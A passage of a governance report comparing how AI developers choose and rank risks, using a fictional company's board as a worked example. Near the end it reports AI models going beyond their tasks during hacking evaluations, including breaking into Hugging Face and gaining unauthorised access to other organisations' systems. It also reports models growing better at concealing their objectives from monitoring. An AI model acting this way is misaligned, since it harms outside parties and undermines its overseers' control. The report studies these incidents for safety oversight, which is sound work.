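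The history of Astra also suggests that the older list matters more in practice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities, a level none of its earlier models had reached. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused work on the model. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the rating. Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it in November with stronger safeguards. The accompanying safety report, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), assesses its capabilities under the three tracked categories of the Preparedness Framework.

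According to Constantin, after the break-in and the findings about Astra, OpenAI began requiring a new kind of monitoring, which takes roughly 20% extra computing, whenever it applies reinforcement learning to its most capable models. But OpenAI has set no level of manipulation ability that would require a similar response. Its staff could still object to a release because of manipulation risk, but they would have to make the case without a set threshold to cite.

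The regulators' list has the advantage of legal force. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under the law, and OpenAI has designated the Frontier Governance Framework for that purpose. OpenAI could therefore break the law by failing to do what that framework promises, whereas its Preparedness Framework is voluntary. Because Delaware courts enforce the duty of oversight more readily for legal obligations than for business risks, an entry on the regulators' list may expose directors to more legal risk, even if engineers spend little time on it.

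A company also has a reason to promise less when its framework has legal force. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, and much of the document describes what the company "may" do or will do "as appropriate". This wording is good legal practice, but it also means that a risk can have its own heading without anyone being required to test for it.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic keeps two lists of risks. It published a separate framework for complying with California's SB 53 in December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Anthropic says the framework covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks of AI sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic's own policy sets no threshold for cyberattacks or nuclear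 weapons.

The two regulatory lists also differ on manipulation. OpenAI wrote its list for both California and the EU, and it includes manipulation, as the EU code requires. Anthropic presented its list as a response to California's law, which doesn't mention political manipulation, and the list doesn't include manipulation. This is the pattern to expect if developers list risks because the law names them, though two companies are a small sample.

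### Shared evidence, copying or regulation

Nearly every developer's list of risks includes weapons, and most include cyberattacks and some form of loss of control. The developers may have reached the same conclusion from the same evidence, or they may have copied one another and then followed the law. A board that wants to rely on this agreement needs to know which, because the agreement is more informative if the developers reached it independently.

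Companies first chose weapons and cyberattacks based on forecasts, rather than in response to regulation or evidence about what models could do. OpenAI tracked both risks in December 2023, nearly two years before California passed SB 53, and says it published its first framework "well before models approached" such levels of ability. Events have since borne out the forecast about cyberattacks, most clearly with Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face.

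Companies have also changed their lists in different directions, which they would have little reason to do if they were only copying each other. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that can survive and copy themselves because it decided that the abilities it first had in mind didn't call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI stopped tracking nuclear weapons as a risk, while Google continued to track them.

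Some developers openly borrow from one another's frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges that Meta's framework partly informed its five criteria for tracking a risk, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Google cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks as part of the discussion that informed its own. Most of this borrowing concerns how to build a framework rather than which risks to include, but how a company builds its framework can affect which risks it tracks. If two companies track only risks they can measure, and both have access to the same tests, they will probably track the same risks.

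Regulation best explains the more recent headings and much of the wording. METR (2025) has released a free framework template, based mainly on the EU code and partly on SB 53. METR warns that it doesn't believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A small developer could still fill it in and have a list of risks that resembled OpenAI's closely, without doing its own threat modelling.

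Companies also influence lawmakers. The EU code and the state laws came after the first frameworks, and Anthropic is now asking legislators to write its four risk categories into law. If they agree, the categories will become legal requirements for the companies, and the lists will look even more alike.

The Shanghai framework covers much the same risks as the American frameworks, although neither SB 53 nor the EU code is likely to have dictated a Chinese laboratory's choices. This suggests that regulation isn't the main cause of the agreement. But the laboratory could read the American frameworks, so it may have copied them.

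On balance, weapons and cyberattacks are on the lists mainly because people in several companies reasoned in a similar way, and the evidence for cyberattacks is now strong. The reasons for listing loss of control are more mixed. Developers worried about self-copying and runaway research before any law required it, but the law seems to have encouraged them to group these worries under that heading. A heading is weak evidence of what a company believes. A threshold, regular tests and a willingness to delay a release are much better evidence, because they cost money.

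### What Larkfield changes

Larkfield's board learns from the comparison that all three leading developers track a risk nobody at Larkfield had suggested, which is AI that automates AI research. The head of the coding agent then mentions that the agent writes much of the code for training the company's next model.

Larkfield's board records automated research as a warning sign under loss of control, since Anthropic seems right that it amplifies other risks. It doesn't get its own entry on the list because it isn't an event. Each quarter, the chief technology officer will report how much of the company's research the agent does and whether staff could still check it.

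The board also adopts Anthropic's idea that loss of control depends on how people use a model. Larkfield gives its model access to the company's training systems, and some agencies use the model with confidential records. The board wants these uses monitored first, even though the model is less capable than the leading ones and might seem to pose little risk if tested on ability alone.

For scams, the employee responsible for manipulation proposes starting from Meta's outcome. It gives testers a specific scenario in which the model runs a long confidence trick, from the first message to the payment. They can build a test for that more easily than for a general ability to manipulate.

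Larkfield's lawyers suggest publishing a short list for regulators and keeping a longer one for the board. The directors prefer a single list that marks which entries the law requires. They fear that with two lists, they would eventually approve one while the company broke a promise in the other.

Discrimination is the hardest risk to decide on. The finance director wants to leave it with the legal department because none of the leading developers' frameworks has a threshold for it. The lawyer who first raised it replies that NVIDIA and Cohere both included it, and that Larkfield is more like Cohere than OpenAI because it sells to banks and employers. The board partly agrees with the lawyer. It leaves discrimination with the legal department but requires the department to test a sample of customers' systems every year instead of waiting for complaints.

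## What the lists leave out

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set no thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks for several serious harms, including discrimination, chatbots that encourage suicide, sexualised pictures of real people, help in seizing power, and slow damage to jobs and skills. Developers can reply that these frameworks are meant for sudden catastrophes and that other policies cover the rest. That division is reasonable, provided the other policies are strong enough to stop a release.

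### Grading the frameworks

In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which it revised in March 2026. The paper grades twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% for a practice it didn't mention and 100% for an exemplary commitment.

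Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

Three of the results concern how developers choose risks.

| What the researchers looked for | Highest scores | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
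| Coverage of known risks | OpenAI 63%, Google DeepMind 43% | Lower |
| A process for finding new kinds of risk | None above 10% | Nine of the twelve scored 0% |
| A stated risk tolerance | Meta 22%, OpenAI 16%, xAI 13% | Almost all below 10% |

A risk tolerance is the most risk a company will accept, where risk depends on both how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. xAI came closer than most to stating one. It set a limit of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but no equivalent for loss of control. None of the twelve companies stated an acceptable probability, so their directors can't tell from their frameworks whether a one-in-a-hundred chance of disaster would be too high.

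Most of the companies also gave little or no reason for leaving risks out. OpenAI and Meta published criteria for including a risk but didn't explain how the excluded risks failed to meet them. OpenAI had once been more open to adding risks. In an early version of its framework, it called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive" and assigned staff to look for new categories.

SaferAI's own criteria have a similar gap. The researchers suggested four areas for coverage of known risks: weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and automated AI research. A developer could therefore gain little by adding suicide or discrimination to its list. Cohere, which includes discriminatory outcomes, came last overall.

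Grades for documents also reveal little about what companies do. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released its Grok 4 model without the usual safety report. A careful company that writes little down would score badly, and a company could earn marks for having a threshold, even one set far too high. The grades go out of date quickly. SaferAI assessed Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which Anthropic has since replaced.

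The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) draws on broader evidence, including incidents, test results and a survey of companies. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on evidence up to June 2026, with separate grades for safety frameworks and current harms. One expert criticised an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and the lack of any discussion of how companies choose risks.

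| Developer | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C |
| Meta | C- | D- |
| xAI | D | F |
| Z.ai | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F |

The top three companies lead on both measures, but below them a better grade on one often doesn't match a better grade on the other. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers with no published framework, scored better on current harms than Meta and xAI, which both have one. Nine companies are too few to prove much, and the harm grades depend partly on laboratory benchmarks. Still, a decent framework looks like only weak evidence that a company's products are safe for ordinary users.

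### Harm to vulnerable chatbot users

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI. Florida had already sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the new suits mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. The states allege that ChatGPT assisted with suicide or failed to discourage it, gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged delusions. They also accuse OpenAI of flattering users and imitating human emotion to make them dependent.

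Families have brought many of the private suits. By December a San Francisco court was handling 33 coordinated cases, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one, a father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to kill himself. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit in which parents allege that the chatbot drew up a schedule for their daughter to come off the medicine that was keeping her alive.

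These are one side's allegations, and a count of lawsuits can't show whether chatbots raise the suicide rate. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million people out of 800 million. Many were presumably in distress before they opened the app, and some may have found it helpful.

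The world's average suicide rate is roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 people in a group of 800 million would die by suicide every year even if chatbots had no effect. If a fault in the model raised that number by 3%, more than 2,000 additional people would die a year. This would meet OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but it would be very hard to detect.

OpenAI responded by introducing parental controls in September 2025. Its standard safety tests for new models already covered self-harm, and a month later it said it would add emotional reliance. The states complain that some of its safeguards are easy to get around. But the tests suggest that this risk is at least partly measurable, which Larkfield's staff doubted when they screened it.

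### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could give xAI's Grok a photo of a real person and have it undress them. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* notes that ordinary photos posted online were enough. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days. It estimated that 3 million were sexualised, including 23,000 of children, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

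The figure for children implies that the sample contained only about 100 such images, so it is approximate, but even half that figure would mean about a thousand images a day. In a more conservative review, The New York Times (2026) put the number of sexualised images of women at 1.8 million or more.

During those same 11 days, xAI completed a new safety framework, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 31 December. It covers malicious use and loss of control. Undressing a child in a photo clearly falls under malicious use. But according to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card*, published in April 2026, the dangerous capabilities the company assessed under the framework were weapons, cybersecurity and manipulation.

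X also had to assess its platform's risks under the EU's Digital Services Act, which should have caught what the safety framework missed. Vergnolle (2026) found in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that none of X's three annual reports assessed Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle also cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

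The German broadcaster DW reported that in January 2026 the company said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing. It also limited image creation to paying subscribers. But Engadget reported that the separate Grok app continued to undress people in images. In July the British MP Jess Asato asked the High Court to make xAI build in permanent safeguards (Stanciuc, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*, 2026). The UK regulator's inquiry into X was still open in mid-October, with no finding on illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

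Under OpenAI's five criteria for tracking a risk, the Grok images would probably fail only the severity criterion, which covers deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. The harm is plausible, and victims can't take back an image once it has spread. Simpler tools for faking nudes already existed, but Grok gave that ability to anyone on X, at enormous scale. The risk is also among the easiest to test for, because anyone with a photo could have found the problem in minutes.

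### Seizing and concentrating power

Most developers' lists of misuse focus on criminals, terrorists and hostile states. But someone who wants to seize power may be a general, an elected leader or an executive at the developer, and may well be a legitimate customer. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated power centralisation among the most severe risks, but none of the three leading developers has a threshold for it.

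There is also little evidence for comparing companies on concentration of power. The Future of Life Institute lists it among the harms its index doesn't capture, and the index's closest measure is military use. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military applications.

The developers' best reply is that they restrict such uses through contracts and training. Anthropic's constitution forbids its Claude models to help anyone seize illegitimate power. The company also gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The refusal is better evidence than a written principle because it cost the company money.

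Still, a developer can only enforce limits on uses it can see. The Future of Life Institute reports that journalists asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. Amodei said he did not know how the system had been used, but that the use did not break Anthropic's rules because a human had made the final decision. A company that does not know how its model is being used would also struggle to notice an official using it to prepare a coup.

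### Slow harm, discrimination and privacy

The index also leaves out environmental harm, effects on education, and the decline in users' ability to think for themselves, because these are hard to measure or to attribute to one company.

Leaving out a threshold is easy to defend for these slow harms and for job losses. Nobody could attribute a rise in unemployment to a particular release, and a developer that held back its model would save few jobs if employers could buy a rival's. But developers should still measure the effects, since they know more than almost anyone about which tasks their customers hand over to AI. Anthropic publishes some of this data in its Economic Index, and any board could ask for a similar report once a year.

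Discrimination and privacy are different because the law already covers them. The state suits against OpenAI accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Bernard and Hendrix describe a similar proposed class action. A legal department can manage such risks without a frontier framework, though NVIDIA and Cohere include discrimination in theirs.

Oversight suits succeed more easily over broken laws than over business risks. Privacy violations and images of child abuse could therefore expose a board to more legal risk than pathogens do, even though the frameworks give pathogens far more space.

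### The case for short lists

The law supports keeping frameworks narrow. California's statute, as reproduced by CounselStack, defines a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to Google's other safety practices. A framework that tried to cover every harm from every product would probably be less effective at preventing a pandemic.

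Developers can also argue that a longer list dilutes attention. This is true of a board, but less true of a whole company, where one team can test for pathogen risks while another checks how a chatbot talks to teenagers. Both teams would need some of the board's time, but one or two extra conditions for release would not take all of it.

The argument that other policies cover the omitted risks is easier to test. Like a good framework, those policies should set a threshold, name someone responsible and give that person the power to stop a release.

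OpenAI provides some support for this argument. In April 2025 it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and withdrew it within days. Some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had gone ahead because its other test results looked good. Afterwards it promised to treat such behaviour, which its framework doesn't track, as a reason to block a launch, even without an exact measurement. But the promise contains no numerical threshold, and California's framework law doesn't enforce it. The state suits over OpenAI's safety claims may put more pressure on the company to keep it.

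Google's arrangements are harder to judge from outside. Earlier versions of its framework named three internal councils that could be involved in safety decisions. Version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which body could halt a deployment independently of executives. If that is unclear for catastrophic risks, outsiders have little reason to assume the arrangements for lesser harms are better.

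Even for the risks their frameworks cover, developers rarely name a person responsible. SaferAI's researchers found that only Anthropic described a dedicated executive risk officer in detail. Anthropic assigned this officer to oversee its scaling policy, so the role may not cover harms outside that policy.

The division of labour failed most clearly at X and xAI. X had a second risk process, backed by law, and still left out the product that caused the scandal. A developer can defend a short framework by pointing to the division of labour, but it should then be able to show, for each serious harm the framework omits, who can stop a release and on what grounds. There is little public evidence that developers can do this.

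### Hazards that nobody has listed

Some critics object to fixed lists altogether, so adding the missing harms would not satisfy them. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, makes this objection and reviews five frameworks dating from December 2023 to March 2025. The paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its warnings about superintelligent AI, but the three write for themselves, not for the institute.

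They compare AI development to crossing a minefield. A sensible person avoids the mines they can detect, tries to build a better detector and allows for the mines they still can't detect. Most frameworks try to avoid known dangers, some try to get better at detecting others, and few allow for dangers that remain undetected. A developer that tests only for listed dangers assumes that everything else is safe enough, usually without giving a reason. Tests can also miss a listed danger, especially if a model hides what it can do.

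Persuasion is the best example Collman and colleagues give of an omitted risk. Anthropic left it out of the commitments in its March 2025 policy because it was "not yet sufficiently understood". In the same policy, Anthropic promised to make a compelling case that the threat models it wasn't evaluating posed no substantial risk. Collman and colleagues reply that poor understanding should make a company's estimate less certain, not remove the risk from the estimate. They would accept an argument that the chance of catastrophe from persuasion was below some stated percentage.

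They contrast this with how older industries treat unknown hazards:

- **Petroleum:** companies often call a hazard "known" only once they have formally documented it and a manager has either accepted it or set out a plan to reduce it. A hazard that one worker knows about still counts as "unknown" if the institution didn't expect it. Investigations of accidents and near misses are meant to move hazards from the second group to the first.
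- **Nuclear power:** operators must understand their plants deeply and build in redundant protection, so that they can often recover even from several unprecedented failures at once.
- **Spaceflight:** NASA frequently publishes estimates of the chance of catastrophic failure, along with the level at which it would stop.

The petroleum industry's definition fits the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users well. Some testers had noticed the model behaving oddly, but the company had no rule for treating their unease as a reason to delay the release. In this sense, the hazard was unknown to OpenAI even though its staff had seen signs of it.

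The demand for numbers is less convincing. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. The programme eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. A published number lets outsiders see such a disagreement, but a board might trust it too much. For hazards nobody has thought of, any figure would be mostly guesswork.

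Protection that works against any hazard may therefore be more useful than an estimate. In its original policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. Collman and colleagues rightly criticise the company for later dropping this promise. A developer that can survive three months without a new model can afford to investigate almost any surprise, and will be less tempted to explain it away than one that needs the launch to pay its bills.

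Collman and colleagues also believe that, given current understanding, disaster is the most likely result if anyone creates superintelligence. Many developers would dispute that, but the argument about lists doesn't depend on it, since a company can overlook ordinary hazards as easily as extraordinary ones.

### Larkfield's conditions for release

Larkfield's board goes through the seven risks on its list and asks who could delay a release because of each one. It finds that nobody could do so over harm to chatbot users. The chatbot's manager offers to take on that responsibility, but the board chooses the head of safety, whose pay doesn't depend on the chatbot's revenue.

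The head of safety writes a fixed set of long conversations in which a simulated user becomes steadily more desperate. Each new model must do at least as well on them as the model Larkfield sells today, a baseline that stays fixed like the 2021 date in OpenAI's weapons threshold. The test doesn't measure how real teenagers respond over several months, so the company also keeps recording near misses.

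Larkfield's model can't edit photographs, so the board sees no need yet to list sexualised images. If the chatbot's manager wants to add image editing, the board must first see a test of what users could do with it. The legal department handles both privacy and discrimination, and has to name one person responsible for each.

The board also borrows the petroleum industry's rule. Any employee can report something odd to a shared log, and within 30 days a named manager must either accept the risk in writing or propose a way to reduce it. The finance director sets aside enough cash to cover a three-month delay. Customer support staff make the first entry in the log after noticing people asking the chatbot how to cut down on their prescribed medicines.

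## Ranking misuse, loss of control and reputational harm

Seven risks remain on Larkfield's list, and its board can watch only two or three of them closely. The finance director suggests testing some ranking rules on three events: a terrorist uses the model to make a biological weapon, Larkfield loses control of the model, and the press links the chatbot to several suicides. The chatbot scandal is the example of reputational harm because most of Larkfield's losses would come from customers leaving.

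The finance director and the head of safety estimate how likely each event is in a given year and how much damage it would do. The company and their figures are invented.

### Four ranking rules

The best-known rule multiplies an event's yearly probability by the loss it would cause. The result is the expected loss, which is the average loss per year over a very long period.

| Event | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year |
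|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot scandal | 30% | $0.5 billion | $0.15 billion |
| Loss of control | 1% | $20 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Weapons misuse | 0.1% | $1,000 billion | $1 billion |

Weapons misuse comes first by this rule, though it is by far the least likely of the three.

A board that doesn't trust its probabilities can rank events by their worst case instead. Weapons misuse comes first again, but the ranking depends on how bad an outcome someone imagines for each event. The head of safety based the $20 billion figure on an agent that destroys the records of thousands of companies. Someone else could describe a model that nobody can ever shut down. Nolan reports that Anthropic has told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". If two events could both end in human extinction, this rule can't rank one above the other.

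The board could also compare how much of the business each event would stop. After a chatbot scandal, Larkfield might have to suspend the chatbot, which brings in 40% of revenue, but it could keep selling everything else. After a weapons attack or a serious loss of control, it would probably have to withdraw the model and lose all its revenue. The finance department can work out the lost revenue from its accounts without guessing at death tolls, but this comparison leaves out harm to people outside the company.

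Finally, the board can ask how far it is able to reduce each risk. Suppose it has $20 million a year to spend on one of them:

- Better tests and more staff could halve the chance of a chatbot scandal, which would cut expected losses by $75 million a year.
- Closer monitoring could cut the chance of losing control by a quarter, which would be worth $50 million.
- More filtering might cut the chance of weapons misuse by only 4%, because Larkfield already blocks the obvious requests and a terrorist could go to another developer. That would be worth $40 million.

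Courts sometimes judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the loss it could have prevented. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugs carried one, but the court still found fault because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it.

The rule works well for dividing a budget, but not for deciding how much attention the board should give each risk. Directors need to know about a risk that money can't reduce, because it may be a reason to stop selling the product.

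| Rule | First | Last |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Weapons misuse | Chatbot scandal |
| Worst case | Weapons misuse | Chatbot scandal |
| Share of the business stopped | Weapons misuse and loss of control, tied | Chatbot scandal |
| How far the company can reduce the risk | Chatbot scandal | Weapons misuse |

### Whose losses count

The finance director objects to the $1,000 billion figure. Investors value Larkfield at $100 billion, so that is the most it can lose. If a weapons attack did ten times as much damage, the company would go bankrupt and other people would bear the rest. The finance director recalculates with Larkfield's own loss capped at $100 billion, and the head of safety adds a version in which weapons misuse is ten times less likely.

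| Event | Expected loss, uncapped | Capped at $100 billion | Uncapped, with misuse ten times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot scandal | $0.15 billion | $0.15 billion | $0.15 billion |
| Loss of control | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Weapons misuse | $1 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |

Under the cap, weapons misuse drops from first to last in the ranking. The attack is as likely and as deadly as before, but the calculation no longer includes the $900 billion in losses to outsiders.

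The directors of any board that answers to investors could be honest, well informed and careful with shareholders' money, and still rank the risk of a biological attack below that of a scandal. Their investors would have no reason to complain. An oversight suit wouldn't correct the ranking, because it recovers only the company's own losses.

American law deliberately created a similar gap for nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for radiation damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The arrangement gets victims paid quickly, but Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap doesn't limit the harm.

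The effect is strongest at small developers, which have much less of their own to lose than a large company with an equally dangerous model. On these figures, weapons misuse would again rank first at a company worth more than $200 billion. Fortune (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at nearly $1 trillion in June, and at that size the cap would hardly matter.

Some investors would want the uncapped figures. A pension fund that owns a little of Larkfield also owns a little of almost everything else, so a disaster costing $1,000 billion would hurt it through many of its other holdings too. A founder whose whole fortune is in Larkfield shares would not have this reason to want them.

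A company's structure can also reduce investors' influence. According to Anthropic's filing, a trust whose trustees have no financial stake can elect a majority of the company's directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Larkfield has no such trust and isn't a public benefit corporation, but its directors had already decided to consider harm to outsiders, so they use the uncapped figures.

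The ranking also depends on the probabilities. If weapons misuse is ten times less likely than the head of safety thinks, it comes last even without a cap. The board would learn almost nothing about whether the head of safety is right from ten years without an attack, because the chance of that is 99.0% if the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 and 99.9% if it is 1 in 10,000. By contrast, ten years without a chatbot scandal would be very surprising if the yearly risk is really 30%.

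Weapons misuse ranks first if its probability is above 1 in 5,000, so the board can at least make the question easier by asking the experts only whether they think the probability is higher or lower than that.

The loss estimates are as uncertain as the probabilities. The $0.5 billion for the chatbot scandal covers only Larkfield's own losses, not the deaths. If 50 people died and the board valued each life at $10 million, the loss would double and the expected loss would rise to $0.3 billion, above that for loss of control. The figure for loss of control leaves out the extreme case. A further 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe would add $1 billion a year and rank loss of control above weapons misuse.

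Calculations like these can show that a risk belongs near the top of the list, but they can't rank the top risks, because reasonable changes to the guesses reverse the order. To rank them, the board needs to know what has actually been happening.

### The case for putting misuse first

Anyone with a credit card can use a general-purpose model, including people who want to hurt others. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that attackers had "already conducted high-profile cyberattacks" using AI to find vulnerabilities, write malware and evade detection. The company added that misuse in biology could do even greater harm.

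There is some evidence about biology too. In an October 2026 reply to a critic of Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that trials of how much the models help people with biology had produced concerning results, and that Anthropic had "seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse our models for bioweapons". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply.

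Amodei was defending the company's record, and the word "potential" could include students and people who are merely curious. A blocked attempt is also evidence that the safeguards work. But a company can count only the attempts it notices. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for help with known chemical and biological weapons. The company had previously missed the gap, and it retroactively took a less favourable view of that risk. During such a gap, a developer is most exposed to misuse and learns least about who is attempting it.

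Misuse might also become more expensive for developers if courts held them liable for what criminals do with their models. Kierans and colleagues argue that AI companies should answer for misuse, just as nuclear operators are liable for harm caused by third parties if they failed to provide adequate security.

The main weakness in the case is that the best-documented misuse is the least severe. Criminals have used AI for hacking, but the $1,000 billion figure in Larkfield's table is for a biological attack that nobody has carried out. A long record of phishing is weak evidence that such an attack is likely.

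### The case for putting loss of control first

In July 2026, a loss of control during an AI evaluation harmed a company that was not involved in the evaluation. On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed that it had caught and contained an "end to end" attack by an autonomous AI agent, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had broken in while OpenAI was evaluating them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

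According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company replaced the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. He still wanted OpenAI to provide $100 million of computing power for building cyber defences and to release the details for others to study (ITPro, *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, 2026). On 30 September, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents, where Painter (2026), the president of METR, gave evidence about this and other incidents across the industry. OpenAI has since changed how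 it trains and tests its strongest models.

Anthropic has had incidents similar to OpenAI's. It searched its records and found four in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three but missed the fourth, which staff found while gathering transcripts to share with METR. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

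The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had a similar experience when it asked Anthropic's Mythos 5 model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and took actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

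That is about one run in five, but customers shouldn't expect anything like that rate, because the testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking and deliberately given the model internet access. In Anthropic's four incidents, the model had been told it was in a simulation, and someone had connected it to the internet by mistake. An AI developer can't take too much comfort from this, because it runs such tests all the time, and a test that escapes is a real attack on other people's systems.

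Better test procedures would prevent many such incidents. What happens as models become more capable is a more worrying question. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR considered the risk of catastrophe from one Claude model's misalignment very low but not negligible. By August, Anthropic had raised its own rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on several claims. The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed. It also argues that safeguards would have a fair chance of preventing a catastrophe if a model were misaligned.

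METR published its assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

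The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Even so, a board should be more worried by their reasoning than reassured by their conclusion. The company's business is improving models, and a model that is safe mainly because it can't do much damage becomes less safe with every improvement.

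METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed the same pattern. With much better access to Anthropic's data, the evaluators agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research had been low in July. They also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Probably the best argument for ranking loss of control highly is that it could weaken a developer's defences against other risks. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its safety research. Misaligned behaviour could undermine that work, as well as safeguards such as the classifiers that block requests for help with weapons. Misuse rarely weakens the defences against loss of control. For example, a fraudster who fools the chatbot does not usually weaken the system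 that monitors the coding agent.

The case has weaknesses too. Known incidents have done little damage compared with what criminals do, and METR's best guess is still that the risk of catastrophe is low, so a director could reasonably decide to wait. But Nolan reports that Anthropic also warned that its models have become better at concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". A board that waits for clearer evidence might therefore end up with less reliable evidence.

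### Where reputational harm belongs

Larkfield's staff had decided to record reputational harm as a consequence of other risks. The communications director now asks the board to reconsider because reputation comes up so often in the industry's largest prospectus.

Anthropic's warnings usually place reputation near the end of a chain of events, after an incident and the reaction of customers or regulators.

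Critics disagree about how candid the filing is. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) highlighted the company's admission that its products could pose an existential risk. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Both readings are fair, because Anthropic names the most extreme harms but, like Larkfield's finance director, counts only what they would cost the company.

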